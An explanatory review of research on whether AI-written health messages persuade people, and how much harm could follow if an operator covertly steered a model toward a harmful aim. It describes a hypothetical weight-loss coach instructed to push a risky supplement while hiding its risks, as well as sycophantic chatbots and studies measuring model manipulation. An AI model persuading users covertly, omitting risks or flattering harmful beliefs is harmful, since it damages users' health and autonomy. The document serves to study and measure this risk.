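# How persuasive AI-written health messaging is when its aim is harmful

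## What do "persuasive" and "harmful" mean for a health message?

Health communication is the use of messages to influence what people believe and do about their health. Examples include anti-smoking advertisements, vaccination reminders and leaflets in doctors' waiting rooms. Large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots, can now write such messages, either as fixed text or as turns in a conversation. Companies also use these models to build coaching products that give users ongoing advice and encouragement on diet, exercise, sleep, mood or treatment.

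A model that can persuade someone to take a daily walk may also be able to persuade someone not to take a medicine. How much that matters depends on what "persuasive" and "harmful" mean. Researchers have called messages persuasive either because readers rated them highly or because the messages changed what readers did. "Harmful" can describe how a message influences a person or the outcome it leads to.

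In an invented example, users of a weight-loss app chat every day with a coach that runs on a language model. The operator, the business that built the app and wrote the model's standing instructions, earns money from a dietary supplement that carries a real health risk. It instructs the model to persuade users to take the supplement without disclosing that aim. Researchers call this steering, which means instructing a model to move people towards a chosen belief or action. Most of the coach's other advice is sound, and the users want to lose weight.

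### From a good rating to a health result

The operator's plan can harm a user's health only after the user finds the coach's message convincing, comes to think well of the supplement, decides to try it, and buys it. The user probably also has to keep taking it until it becomes a habit. Studies of persuasion measure different steps in this sequence.

The lowest level of persuasion is perceived message effectiveness, which *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* defines as the target audience's ratings of a message's likely persuasive impact. Attitude and intention come next. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, define an attitude as an overall evaluation, in this case of doing something, and an intention as a decision or self-instruction to act. The higher levels are a single act, a lasting habit and a health result.

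Research on AI persuasion mostly measures attitudes and rarely measures behaviour. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) collected twelve experimental comparisons between models and human persuaders. It classes the outcome as attitude in ten of them, although two of those ten used only ratings of the message. One comparison measured intention, and one measured behaviour, as the rate at which people taking a quiz complied with the persuader. Four of the comparisons concerned health, and none of those four measured behaviour.

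### Three ways to state one effect

Suppose the operator of the weight-loss app runs a test. A thousand users read a plain fact sheet about the supplement, and another thousand discuss it with the coach. In the first group 100 people buy it; in the second, 150 do.

The simplest description is the difference in percentage points, which is 15% minus 10%, or 5 points. An odds ratio compares odds, which are buyers divided by non-buyers. The odds are 100/900, or 0.11, after the fact sheet and 150/850, or 0.18, after the coach, and the second divided by the first is about 1.59. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The share of buyers rose by half, from 10% to 15%, although the ratio of 1.59 is easy to misread as "59% more likely to buy".

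A standardised effect, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation). For a yes-or-no outcome such as a purchase, statisticians imagine an underlying inclination to buy that varies from person to person, with a purchase wherever it passes some threshold. A common conversion is then

*d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

which here gives roughly 0.46 × 0.55, or about 0.25. By the convention that Conner and Norman follow, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

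The three measures come apart when the starting rate changes:

| Buyers after the fact sheet | Buyers after the coach | Difference | Odds ratio | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 points | 1.59 | about 0.25 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.59 | about 0.25 |
| 50% | 61% | 11 points | 1.59 | about 0.25 |

Readers can't tell from an odds ratio or a *d* how many people changed their behavior unless they also know the starting rate. An effect is called "small" only in comparison with the ordinary variation between people, so a small effect on purchases of a dangerous product can still lead to many injured customers.

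### How much survives each step

Ratings are the weakest guide to whether a message persuades. *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs, Perceived Harms* reports a randomised trial in which 569 young adults in Vermont saw either eight messages against vaping or eight about sun safety. Those who saw the vaping messages responded well to them, but across the full sample the messages had no effect on beliefs about vaping, perceived harms or behaviour.

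Among people who saw the vaping messages, those who rated them more effective had lower odds, a month later, of intending to try cigarettes. But because this compares people with one another, it doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's intentions, or which of two messages would change more minds. Someone already wary of tobacco may both rate a warning highly and plan to stay off cigarettes, even if the warning had no effect. Hölbling and colleagues add that ratings may overstate success, because people give the answers they think they ought to give or because the question is hypothetical.

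Attitudes and intentions are better guides to behaviour. Conner and Norman report a review of 87 interventions that had shifted attitudes by an average of 0.47, in which behaviour shifted by 0.38. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* and found that a change of 0.66 in intention went with a change of 0.36 in behaviour. In eleven experiments on exercise, a gain of 0.45 in intention yielded a gain of only 0.15 in activity. Depending on the review, the change in behaviour was between about a third and four fifths as large as the change in attitude or intention. These figures overstate the effect of the average message, because the reviews included only experiments that had succeeded in changing the attitude or the intention.

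Influence can also change behaviour without much change in intention. Webb and Sheeran found fifteen further experiments in which intention had barely changed (0.07) but behaviour had still changed by 0.20. A study that measured only intention would have missed most of that effect, so questionnaires may fail to detect covert steering.

In *Beyond the cross‐section*, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 46% of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. This is partly because intentions change. In one study they describe, about half the variation in exercise intentions came from changes within the same people over time. They recommend offering support when a person is ready to act. An app in daily contact with its users could time a sales pitch in the same way.

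Intention is still a useful measure for ranking messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the differences between versions were very similar for attitude, intention and behaviour. If one version beats another on intention, it will probably beat it on behaviour too. This is compatible with the losses above, because the ranking can stay the same while the absolute effect shrinks.

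Habits take longer to form. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed experiments on healthy habits and found only four that reported how long they took to form. Two gave median times of 59 and 66 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study of healthy eating with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. One fixed message is unlikely to get many people to form a habit. A coach that talks to them every day for three months has a better chance, though these experiments did not test one.

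A real change in behaviour does not always produce a measurable change in health. *Effectiveness of Physical Activity-Led Workplace Health Promotion Interventions* covers 27 studies of workplace exercise programmes that measured clinical outcomes, and 15 of them found statistically significant improvements. The same uncertainty applies to harm. Some people who buy and take a risky supplement will be unharmed, and any estimate of the damage needs to account for them.

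### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" in its broad everyday sense, which covers both honest argument and trickery, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion means trying to change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation means trying to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Playing on someone's emotions to get them to act can be another, even if they end up believing nothing false.

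Emotion alone does not make a message manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that feelings can carry information that bears on a decision, so a warm coach who offers good reasons is still persuading rationally. Framing, which presents the same facts in a different light, is harder to classify. A message might describe what a person stands to lose from a health choice instead of what they stand to gain. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and El-Sayed and colleagues list framing around a reference point among the features that can contribute to harmful persuasion. But an accurate statement of what a person risks by skipping a cancer screening hardly damages their judgement. Whether a frame counts as manipulation depends on whether it degrades decision-making, which is the part of the definition that an outsider can least easily observe. Real conversations also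 mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

The same paper separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the injury to a person's autonomy or reasoning when someone manipulates them, whatever the result. Outcome harm is the bad result itself, such as illness, lost money or missed treatment. The paper holds that rational persuasion causes no process harm but can cause outcome harm. A model might give someone sound reasons to eat better, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Encouraging people to track calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

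In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to measurement. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, but does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. They therefore measured how often a model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how much it changed beliefs and behaviour (its efficacy). Their experiments at Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants and included a choice between fictitious supplements.

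Tone is a poor guide to either kind of harm. The coach in the weight-loss app could describe the supplement's benefits accurately and in a kind voice, but leave out the risk. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably not accept this as rational persuasion, since cherry-picking is also on their list, but a reader looking for threats or lies would find nothing wrong. The same coach could shame a user into taking a walk that does them good, which would be a process harm with a healthy outcome.

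El-Sayed and colleagues favour putting more effort into process harms, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the user. That makes sense when a developer has to judge a model before release. But this focus can miss harmful health messages, because the most plausible commercial abuse is polite and largely factual.

### Kinds of harmful end, and who chooses them

Harmful aims differ in what a person has to do for them to succeed. Dangerous self-restriction, such as extreme dieting or overexercise, takes repeated effort, so a persuader has to keep influencing someone for weeks. The seller of a useless or risky product makes money from a single purchase, although bodily harm may depend on continued use. A useless remedy may do most of its damage by displacing one that works. Abandoning treatment means stopping an effective medicine or following a wrong plan instead. Refusing prevention means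 turning down a vaccine or a screening test.

Research on behaviour change suggests that some of these are easier to bring about than others. In the review of attitude experiments that Conner and Norman describe, successful interventions had smaller effects on things people do often, such as eating, than on rare ones, such as cancer screening. They also had larger effects when they encouraged a behaviour than when they discouraged one. This pattern suggests that a single purchase is an easier target than a lasting diet. The gap between intention and action may offer less protection when a message urges refusal, because missing an appointment only requires staying at home, while exercising takes effort. Both points are inferences from research whose health examples are mostly attempts to help people, and harmful advice may meet more resistance.

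An operator may set the harmful aim, as in the weight-loss app, or an advertiser may pay for the coach to favour a product. The aim may also come from a user who asks for help with a dangerous diet or for a message to talk a relative out of treatment. Each of these is misuse, because somebody has deliberately used the model for a harmful end. "Misuse" is an awkward word when the user is ill and wants to starve, but the aim is still that person's and the model's skill still serves it.

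Sometimes a message is harmful though nobody chose that aim. A model may get a treatment wrong, or it may be sycophantic, meaning that it adjusts its answers to match the user's view whether or not that view is correct. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a mental health chatbot that keeps confirming a user's belief that nobody understands them, which discourages the user from seeking professional help. If the weight-loss coach praised ever stricter eating because the user seemed to want praise, that would also be an accident rather than misuse, though the injury could be just as bad. Nobody has a reason to refine a mistake, but an operator with a motive can compare wordings and keep whichever sells the most.

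## How far does health messaging change behaviour, whoever writes it?

Health campaigners and advertisers compared wordings long before language models existed, and psychologists have run experiments on frightening health messages since the 1950s. Their results show how persuasive human writers have been with these techniques, and a model is unusually persuasive only if it does better using them.

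Four reviews cover the techniques a health coach is most likely to use. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled experiments on fear appeals, which warn people of the harm they face if they ignore the advice. Gallagher and Updegraff (2012), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, compared messages about what people gain by acting with messages about what they lose by not acting. Noar, Benac and Harris (2007), in *Does Tailoring Matter?*, studied printed material fitted to the reader. Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing*, studied a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons to change.

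The framing and tailoring reviews report a correlation, *r*, between the message people received and what they did. For small effects and groups of equal size, *d* is about twice *r*, so all four results fit on one scale:

| Technique | Evidence pooled | Compared with | Outcome | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear appeal | 248 samples, 27,372 people | a milder message or none | attitude, intention and behaviour combined | 0.29 |
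| Gain framing, for prevention | part of a set of 94 studies | loss framing | behaviour | about 0.17 (*r* = 0.083) |
| Tailored print | 57 studies, 58,454 people | generic material or none | behaviour | about 0.15 (*r* = 0.074) |
| Motivational interviewing | 119 studies | no treatment, usual care or another treatment | mostly behaviour | 0.22 |

These effects are all small by the usual convention, and they measure different things. The figure for fear is roughly how much more a strong message persuades than a weak one or none. The figure for framing is the difference in effect between two messages that both try to persuade, so it could be close to zero even if both worked well.

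### Fear appeals

A fear appeal typically makes a threat seem severe, makes the reader feel personally at risk, and then recommends a way to avoid it. According to the extended parallel process model, a leading theory of these messages, frightened people act against the danger if they believe that the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and that they could manage it (self-efficacy). Otherwise they deal with their fear by avoiding or dismissing the message. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that people reacted most defensively when a message presented a strong threat but gave them little assurance that they could avert it.

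Tannenbaum and colleagues found some support for this theory. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they did not. The effect was also 0.43 for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for things they must keep doing, such as exercising. In 21 samples that compared several levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, although results varied widely between studies, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a check on whether people felt afraid.

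Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, from 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Their overall effect was almost the same, at 0.31. Messages that told readers the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages without that information. Telling readers they were capable of taking the action made no detectable difference. The seller of a useless remedy can just as easily claim that it works. However, the messages in these experiments mostly recommended things that do work, and readers may be more suspicious of a supplement.

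Critics of fear appeals argue that they provoke defensive reactions and rarely succeed. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces this dispute back several decades. The critics' best evidence is a review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), cited by Bigsby and Albarracín, in which eight comparisons gave an effect on behaviour of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. With so few comparisons, that result is consistent with either a modest effect or none.

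Estimates of how much risk messages change vaccination depend heavily on which experiments a review includes. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) included only experiments that had made people feel more at risk. Across all topics, the effect was 0.31 on intention and 0.23 on behaviour, and for vaccination it was 0.38 and 0.33. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* (Parsons, Newby and French, 2018) pooled 16 vaccination trials whether or not the message had changed people's sense of risk. It found effects of 0.14 on intention and 0.04 on uptake, neither distinguishable from zero. The messages in these trials had barely raised people's sense of risk (0.16).

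For a typical leaflet, the lower figures are the better guide. An operator who can test many messages and drop the failures might get closer to the higher figures. Direct evidence on behaviour is scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, but only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal produced no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

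### Gains and losses

The theory behind framing draws on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. People tend to take more risks when they are thinking about losses. A screening test feels risky because it may bring bad news, so a message about losses should suit screening. Preventive steps such as sunscreen or exercise carry no such risk, so a message about gains should suit them.

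Gallagher and Updegraff found half of this pattern. Gain framing did slightly better at changing prevention behaviour, particularly for skin cancer, smoking and physical activity, but not attitudes or intentions. They found no difference for screening. The advantage may also fade. The correlation was 0.15 when researchers measured behaviour immediately and 0.08 at a later follow-up, though the drop could be due to chance according to the more conservative of two statistical tests.

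Other reviews give even less reason to prefer one frame. O'Keefe and Jensen (2007) pooled 93 prevention studies of 21,656 people and found that gain framing had an advantage of only *r* = 0.03, largely from messages about dental hygiene. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) reports no significant difference across 32 studies of 11,814 people. A newer meta-analysis, *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity*, found differences of 0.10 for intention and 0.15 for behaviour among inactive adults, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference.

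So a general rule about framing is of little use to a writer, but wording can still matter. The results of the physical activity studies differed by more than chance would explain, and a frame that is less effective on average may work better with a particular audience.

### Tailoring and counselling

A writer tailors a message by collecting information about a person, such as their habits, worries and readiness to change, and using it to decide what to include. The reader gets fewer irrelevant points and may pay more attention to the rest. Researchers automated this long before chatbots, using questionnaires and libraries of prewritten text.

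A tailored message usually beats a generic one by a small margin. *How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions* cites a review of smoking materials in which tailoring raised the success rate by a relative 28%. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* summarises a meta-analysis of computer tailoring by Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010), which covered 88 studies and 106,243 people. In the mammography studies, 56% of women who received tailored messages had regular screening, against 50% in the control groups, an odds ratio of 1.27 or a standardised effect of about 0.13. Results did not differ significantly between messages delivered on paper, on a computer or by automated telephone call.

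The older evidence gives little support for expecting a coach that keeps learning about its user to do much better than a letter based on one questionnaire. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* describes a meta-analysis of web programmes in which dynamic tailoring, which updates as the person's answers change, had no advantage over static tailoring. But the comparison wasn't fair, because the dynamic programmes tended to deal with chronic illness and to follow people for longer, both of which are associated with weaker effects. These programmes also chose from prewritten text, whereas a language model can respond to whatever the user says.

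Motivational interviewing is the closest human equivalent to an AI deployed as a health coach. The counsellor avoids arguing, asks open questions, reflects the answers back and encourages people to state their own reasons for change. The idea is that people find their own arguments more convincing than a professional's. Lundahl and colleagues found an effect size of 0.28 against weak comparisons such as a waiting list. Against other specific treatments, it was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from structured attention of any kind.

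The effect also wears off. In *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*, people who received the counselling were more active than the comparison groups for up to a year, but the gap tended to shrink, and there was no clear evidence of one beyond that. For smoking, *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* reports a small effect on quitting after six to twelve months.

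Patients with eating disorders are an important exception. *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders* puts the effect on their motivation to change at 0.03, although only three studies had comparable scores. A technique that relies on people's own reasons may not work well when an illness gives them strong reasons not to change. By the same logic, a coach that drew out such a person's reasons for restricting food might meet less resistance than a therapist does, though these trials did not test that.

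### Converting intention into behaviour

Many studies of persuasion stop at intention, so anyone estimating harm has to guess how much behaviour would follow. Dividing Webb and Sheeran's average change in behaviour by their average change in intention gives a simple rule:

change in behaviour ≈ (0.36 ÷ 0.66) × change in intention ≈ 0.55 × change in intention

For a message that shifts intention by 0.31, the average in Sheeran, Harris and Epton's review, the rule predicts a shift of about 0.17 in behaviour. If 100 people in a thousand would have acted without the message, about 131 would act with it.

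That review also measured behaviour, which allows a rough check of the rule. The rule's predictions were about the right size, but one was too low and the other too high. The observed shift in behaviour was 0.23, somewhat more than predicted. For messages that raised people's sense of risk and both kinds of efficacy together, intention rose by 0.98 and behaviour by 0.45, less than the predicted 0.53.

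One reason is that the ratio differs between behaviours. In Webb and Sheeran's exercise experiments it was about a third, which would turn the same shift in intention into only 18 extra people per thousand. Another is that the rule predicts no change in behaviour without a change in intention, and the fifteen experiments in which intention hardly moved contradict that. A straight line through Webb and Sheeran's two sets of averages gives

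change in behaviour ≈ 0.18 + 0.27 × change in intention

and about 50 extra people per thousand. This line is only an illustration, since the two sets of experiments differed in other ways too. Still, it shows that one measured shift in intention is compatible with anything from about 20 to 50 additional people, depending on the assumptions.

Correlations between intention and behaviour can't replace the rule, even though they look more precise. They don't show what would happen if a message changed someone's intention. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 across many behaviours, and *Inconsistency between words and deeds* reports 0.41 for exercise, from 109 samples and 47,548 people. People who intend to exercise do more of it than people who don't, but habit, free time or good health might produce both the intention and the exercise.

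The gap between intention and behaviour also depends on what happens after the message. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* lists planning and a sense of control among the most likely influences on whether people follow through. Unlike a leaflet, a coach can help someone choose a day, remind them when it arrives and link to a shop. A ratio taken mostly from other kinds of programme may therefore be too low for coaching.

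Researchers disagree about whether measuring intention is enough. Dablander and colleagues argued that experiments on interventions must measure behaviour to support meaningful conclusions. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, answered that behaviour is not the only valid goal of such research. The exchange was about climate action, but it applies equally to health. Measuring intention is enough to learn which kind of message motivates people, but estimating how many people a message would injure requires measuring behaviour.

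### Do ratings pick the better message?

Intention works much better for choosing between two messages. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* reports that, in O'Keefe's comparison of outcomes, the message that did better on intention also did better on behaviour in 102 of 109 cases (94%). For attitude, the figure was 49 of 60 (82%).

Perceived message effectiveness performs far worse. In an earlier review, *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), O'Keefe examined 151 pairs of messages and found that the one people rated higher was the more persuasive in only 58% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

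Other researchers defended the ratings. Cappella (2018) argued that they are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Noar, Barker and Yzer (2018) objected that the underlying studies differed too much in design and in how they measured ratings. *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages* cites an older meta-analysis that found a substantial correlation between perceived and actual effectiveness.

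These findings conflict less than they appear to. The correlation may only reflect differences between people, as in the vaping trial. When two messages are almost equally persuasive, no measure will reliably identify the more persuasive one, so the 58% figure may partly reflect how similar the messages in each pair were. O'Keefe's criticism still holds for choosing a message in practice, and it applies to any comparison of models with human writers that relies on ratings alone.

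### Human messages that do harm

Almost all of this research tests messages meant to help. There is less evidence on harmful messages, and for the most important case it is all observational.

Lovato, Watts and Stead (2011), in *Impact of tobacco advertising and promotion on increasing adolescent smoking behaviours*, reviewed 19 studies that followed more than 29,000 young people who did not smoke regularly at the start. In 18 of the studies, those who were more aware of tobacco advertising or more receptive to it were more likely to try cigarettes or become smokers later. These are correlations, and researchers can't remove every difference between the groups. For example, a teenager who is already curious about smoking may notice more advertisements. But the exposure came before the smoking, and nearly every study found the same pattern. An experiment that assigned children to years of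 cigarette advertising could test whether the link is causal, but it would be unethical. Most public-health researchers believe the link is causal. If it is, it reflects repeated exposure over years, and an experiment with a single message would miss most of the effect.

Researchers have run small experiments on websites that promote eating disorders. Bardone-Cone and Cass (2007) randomly assigned 235 female students to view a pro-anorexia website, a fashion website or one about home decoration. Those who saw the pro-anorexia site felt worse afterwards, had lower self-esteem and saw themselves as heavier. Jett, LaPorte and Wanchisn (2010) found that healthy students who spent ninety minutes on such sites ate less during the following week. Both experiments found short-term effects in volunteers who had not sought out this material, but they do not show that the sites cause eating disorders.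 Surveys find more disordered eating among people who visit such sites, but this may be partly because people who are already ill seek them out.

In the largest experiment, *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA*, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) recruited about 4,000 people in each country before any vaccine was available to the public. They randomly assigned three quarters to see misinformation that had circulated on social media and the rest to see accurate information. Before seeing either, 54% of the British participants and 43% of the Americans said they would definitely accept a vaccine. The misinformation lowered that share by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States, relative to the accurate information.

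On the standardised scale this is a fall of roughly 0.14 or 0.15, about the same size as the 0.14 rise in intention that Parsons and colleagues found for messages in favour of vaccination. The similarity is only suggestive, because the trials differed in their audiences, vaccines and comparison groups. Loomba and colleagues measured intention immediately after a brief exposure and did not track who was vaccinated, so the effect on uptake could have been smaller. People who see the same claims repeatedly might respond more strongly than those who see them once.

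Well-meant messages can cause harm too. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, intended to encourage vaccination, increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. This is consistent with Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding of no backfiring on average, because a few messages can do harm even when the average effect is positive. An operator who never measures a message's effect won't know whether it helped or did harm.

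How much people already know may matter more than whether a message is helpful or harmful. Smart and Fejer (1974), one of the older experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, tested frightening messages about drugs. Warnings about marijuana had almost no effect on intentions among users (−0.17) or non-users (−0.05), but a warning about a drug the researchers had invented had an effect of 1.66. This is a single result from 194 people, but it fits the idea that people are easier to persuade about something they have never heard of. Someone selling an unfamiliar supplement would have that advantage over someone urging a patient to stop a medicine they have taken for years.

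## Are model-written health messages more persuasive than human-written ones?

In studies up to early 2025, language models and people were about equally persuasive on average. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of *g* = 0.02 in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which rules out a large average advantage for either. But the average doesn't reliably predict how a particular message will perform, because results varied widely between studies, and about 76% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance.

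Hölbling and colleagues included a study only if it compared a model's messages directly with people's, kept the comparison groups independent, measured some form of persuasion and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect. Of the 49 papers they read in full, they excluded 38 because of their design and four because they lacked the necessary data.

The remaining studies are easier to compare, but few of them tested anything like a health coach. The four health comparisons involved 1,979 people, 11% of the total, and all four tested a single fixed message that was not tailored to the reader. Two used GPT-3, released in 2020, and two used GPT-4, released in 2023. Even the newest model in the whole collection, Claude Sonnet 3.7, dates from early 2025.

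Hölbling and colleagues also looked for causes of the variation between studies. The model, the format and the topic made no detectable difference on their own, but a regression with all three explained 82% of the variation. It predicts an advantage of 0.44 for GPT-4 over a human in conversations about health. That figure would matter a great deal for a health coach, but no study in the collection tested GPT-4 in conversations about health. The regression also estimates six numbers from only twelve results, and it implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

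In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) later had a system of AI agents carry out a meta-analysis on nearly the same question. The average was somewhat higher than in the first analysis, with an advantage for models of 0.14 and an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. The team, which includes two of the researchers behind the first analysis, considers the two results broadly similar, though their intervals barely overlap. The system accepted a wider range of control messages, missed two of the original seven studies and mistakenly included a study that measured only preferences. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that models have become more persuasive than people.

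### A leaflet, an AI message and a chatbot

The most informative health comparison is a trial of messages about bowel cancer screening. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) analysed 915 American adults aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened. Each was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read an expert-written patient leaflet from a medical journal, another read a message of the same length by GPT-4.1, and a third chatted with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to use motivational interviewing. The control group read a short story about a cat and a dog.

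Everyone spent at least three minutes on the task. Before and after it, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a stool test or a colonoscopy in the next year. The table gives the gain in each group relative to the control group.

| Message | Stool test | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert leaflet | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Single AI message | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| AI chatbot | 13.8 points | 4.6 points |

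For the stool test, the single message was more persuasive than the leaflet by 5.3 points and the chatbot by 6.2, or about 0.25 and 0.29 on the standardised scale. For colonoscopy, neither did detectably better than the leaflet. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI may be most persuasive when a decision is unfamiliar and easy to carry out. Many people know little about stool tests but have firm views on colonoscopies. This fits the older experiment, in which a warning about an invented drug persuaded people far more than one about marijuana.

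However, the comparison was uneven. The leaflet was an educational summary of the benefits and harms of screening, while GPT-4.1 was instructed to persuade. The model was also given the leaflet's text and seven details about each reader, including age, education and political views. A human writer with the same brief and information might have been just as persuasive. The trial is good evidence that a health service could raise screening intentions by replacing its standard leaflet, but weaker evidence that the model is more persuasive than the experts.

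### What readers prefer

Most of the other health comparisons rely on ratings, which are a weak guide to persuasion. The earliest, *Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-3's short messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination and is now mainly of historical interest. According to Sehgal and colleagues, GPT-3's messages outperformed posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But the outcome was only perceived message effectiveness.

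In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, Xia, Song and Zhu (2025) asked 60 students in China to rate messages on 17 themes about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer. Students rated GPT-4's message as more persuasive on four themes, including side effects and misconceptions, and the human message as more persuasive on convenience. The other twelve themes showed no clear difference. With 17 tests, about one false positive is likely by chance, and only three differences, all favoring GPT-4, would remain significant after a strict correction.

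*Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (Huang, Berry and colleagues, 2025) found that 87 adults in a weight-loss trial rated messages from an experienced professional coach as more helpful than those from GPT-3.5, an older model, by a margin of 0.55. The coach and the model each wrote short coaching messages from the same five sets of data on weight, eating and exercise. Participants did not know who had written which messages.

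After one round of feedback, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to be more encouraging and empathetic, with touches of humour. This removed most of the gap between the model and the coach. A second group of participants preferred the coach by only 0.15 and mistook half of the new AI messages for human ones.

Other raters have preferred the model from the start. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review, describes a British study in which 58 people judged exercise advice for hypothetical cases and rated GPT's advice as more engaging and effective than advice from either laypeople or health professionals. These results may differ simply because the human writers differed, since one coach and a handful of messages can't represent a whole profession.

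In late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues measured how messages in favour of a public smoking ban changed people's attitudes (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). Messages by GPT-3-era models raised support by 3.6 points out of 100, and messages by laypeople raised it by 3.4. AI messages that people had picked as the best of five raised it by 5.0 points, but the extra gain from this selection was not statistically significant.

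### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI can be more persuasive than people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Their partner was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

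| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The best experts could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The researchers later let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching cut the AI's lead over them from 6.0 points to 4.1 in comparisons within each experiment. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

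In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. The AI's advantage therefore extended to a real choice, though participants had at most £1 to give.

Most of the effect faded. When the researchers surveyed participants in the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

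None of the conversations was about the participants' own health. People may resist more when the advice affects their body or when they have a doctor to ask, but they may resist less if they came to the app for help.

### Newer models or weaker rivals?

Hackenburg and colleagues found a large AI advantage, whereas the earlier average was close to zero. Weak human opponents can't explain the difference, because the study's human persuaders were unusually good and better persuaders narrowed the AI's lead. The choice of comparison matters more in the health studies. An educational leaflet is easier to beat than a persuasive one, and none of those studies compared an AI health coach with a human one in live conversation.

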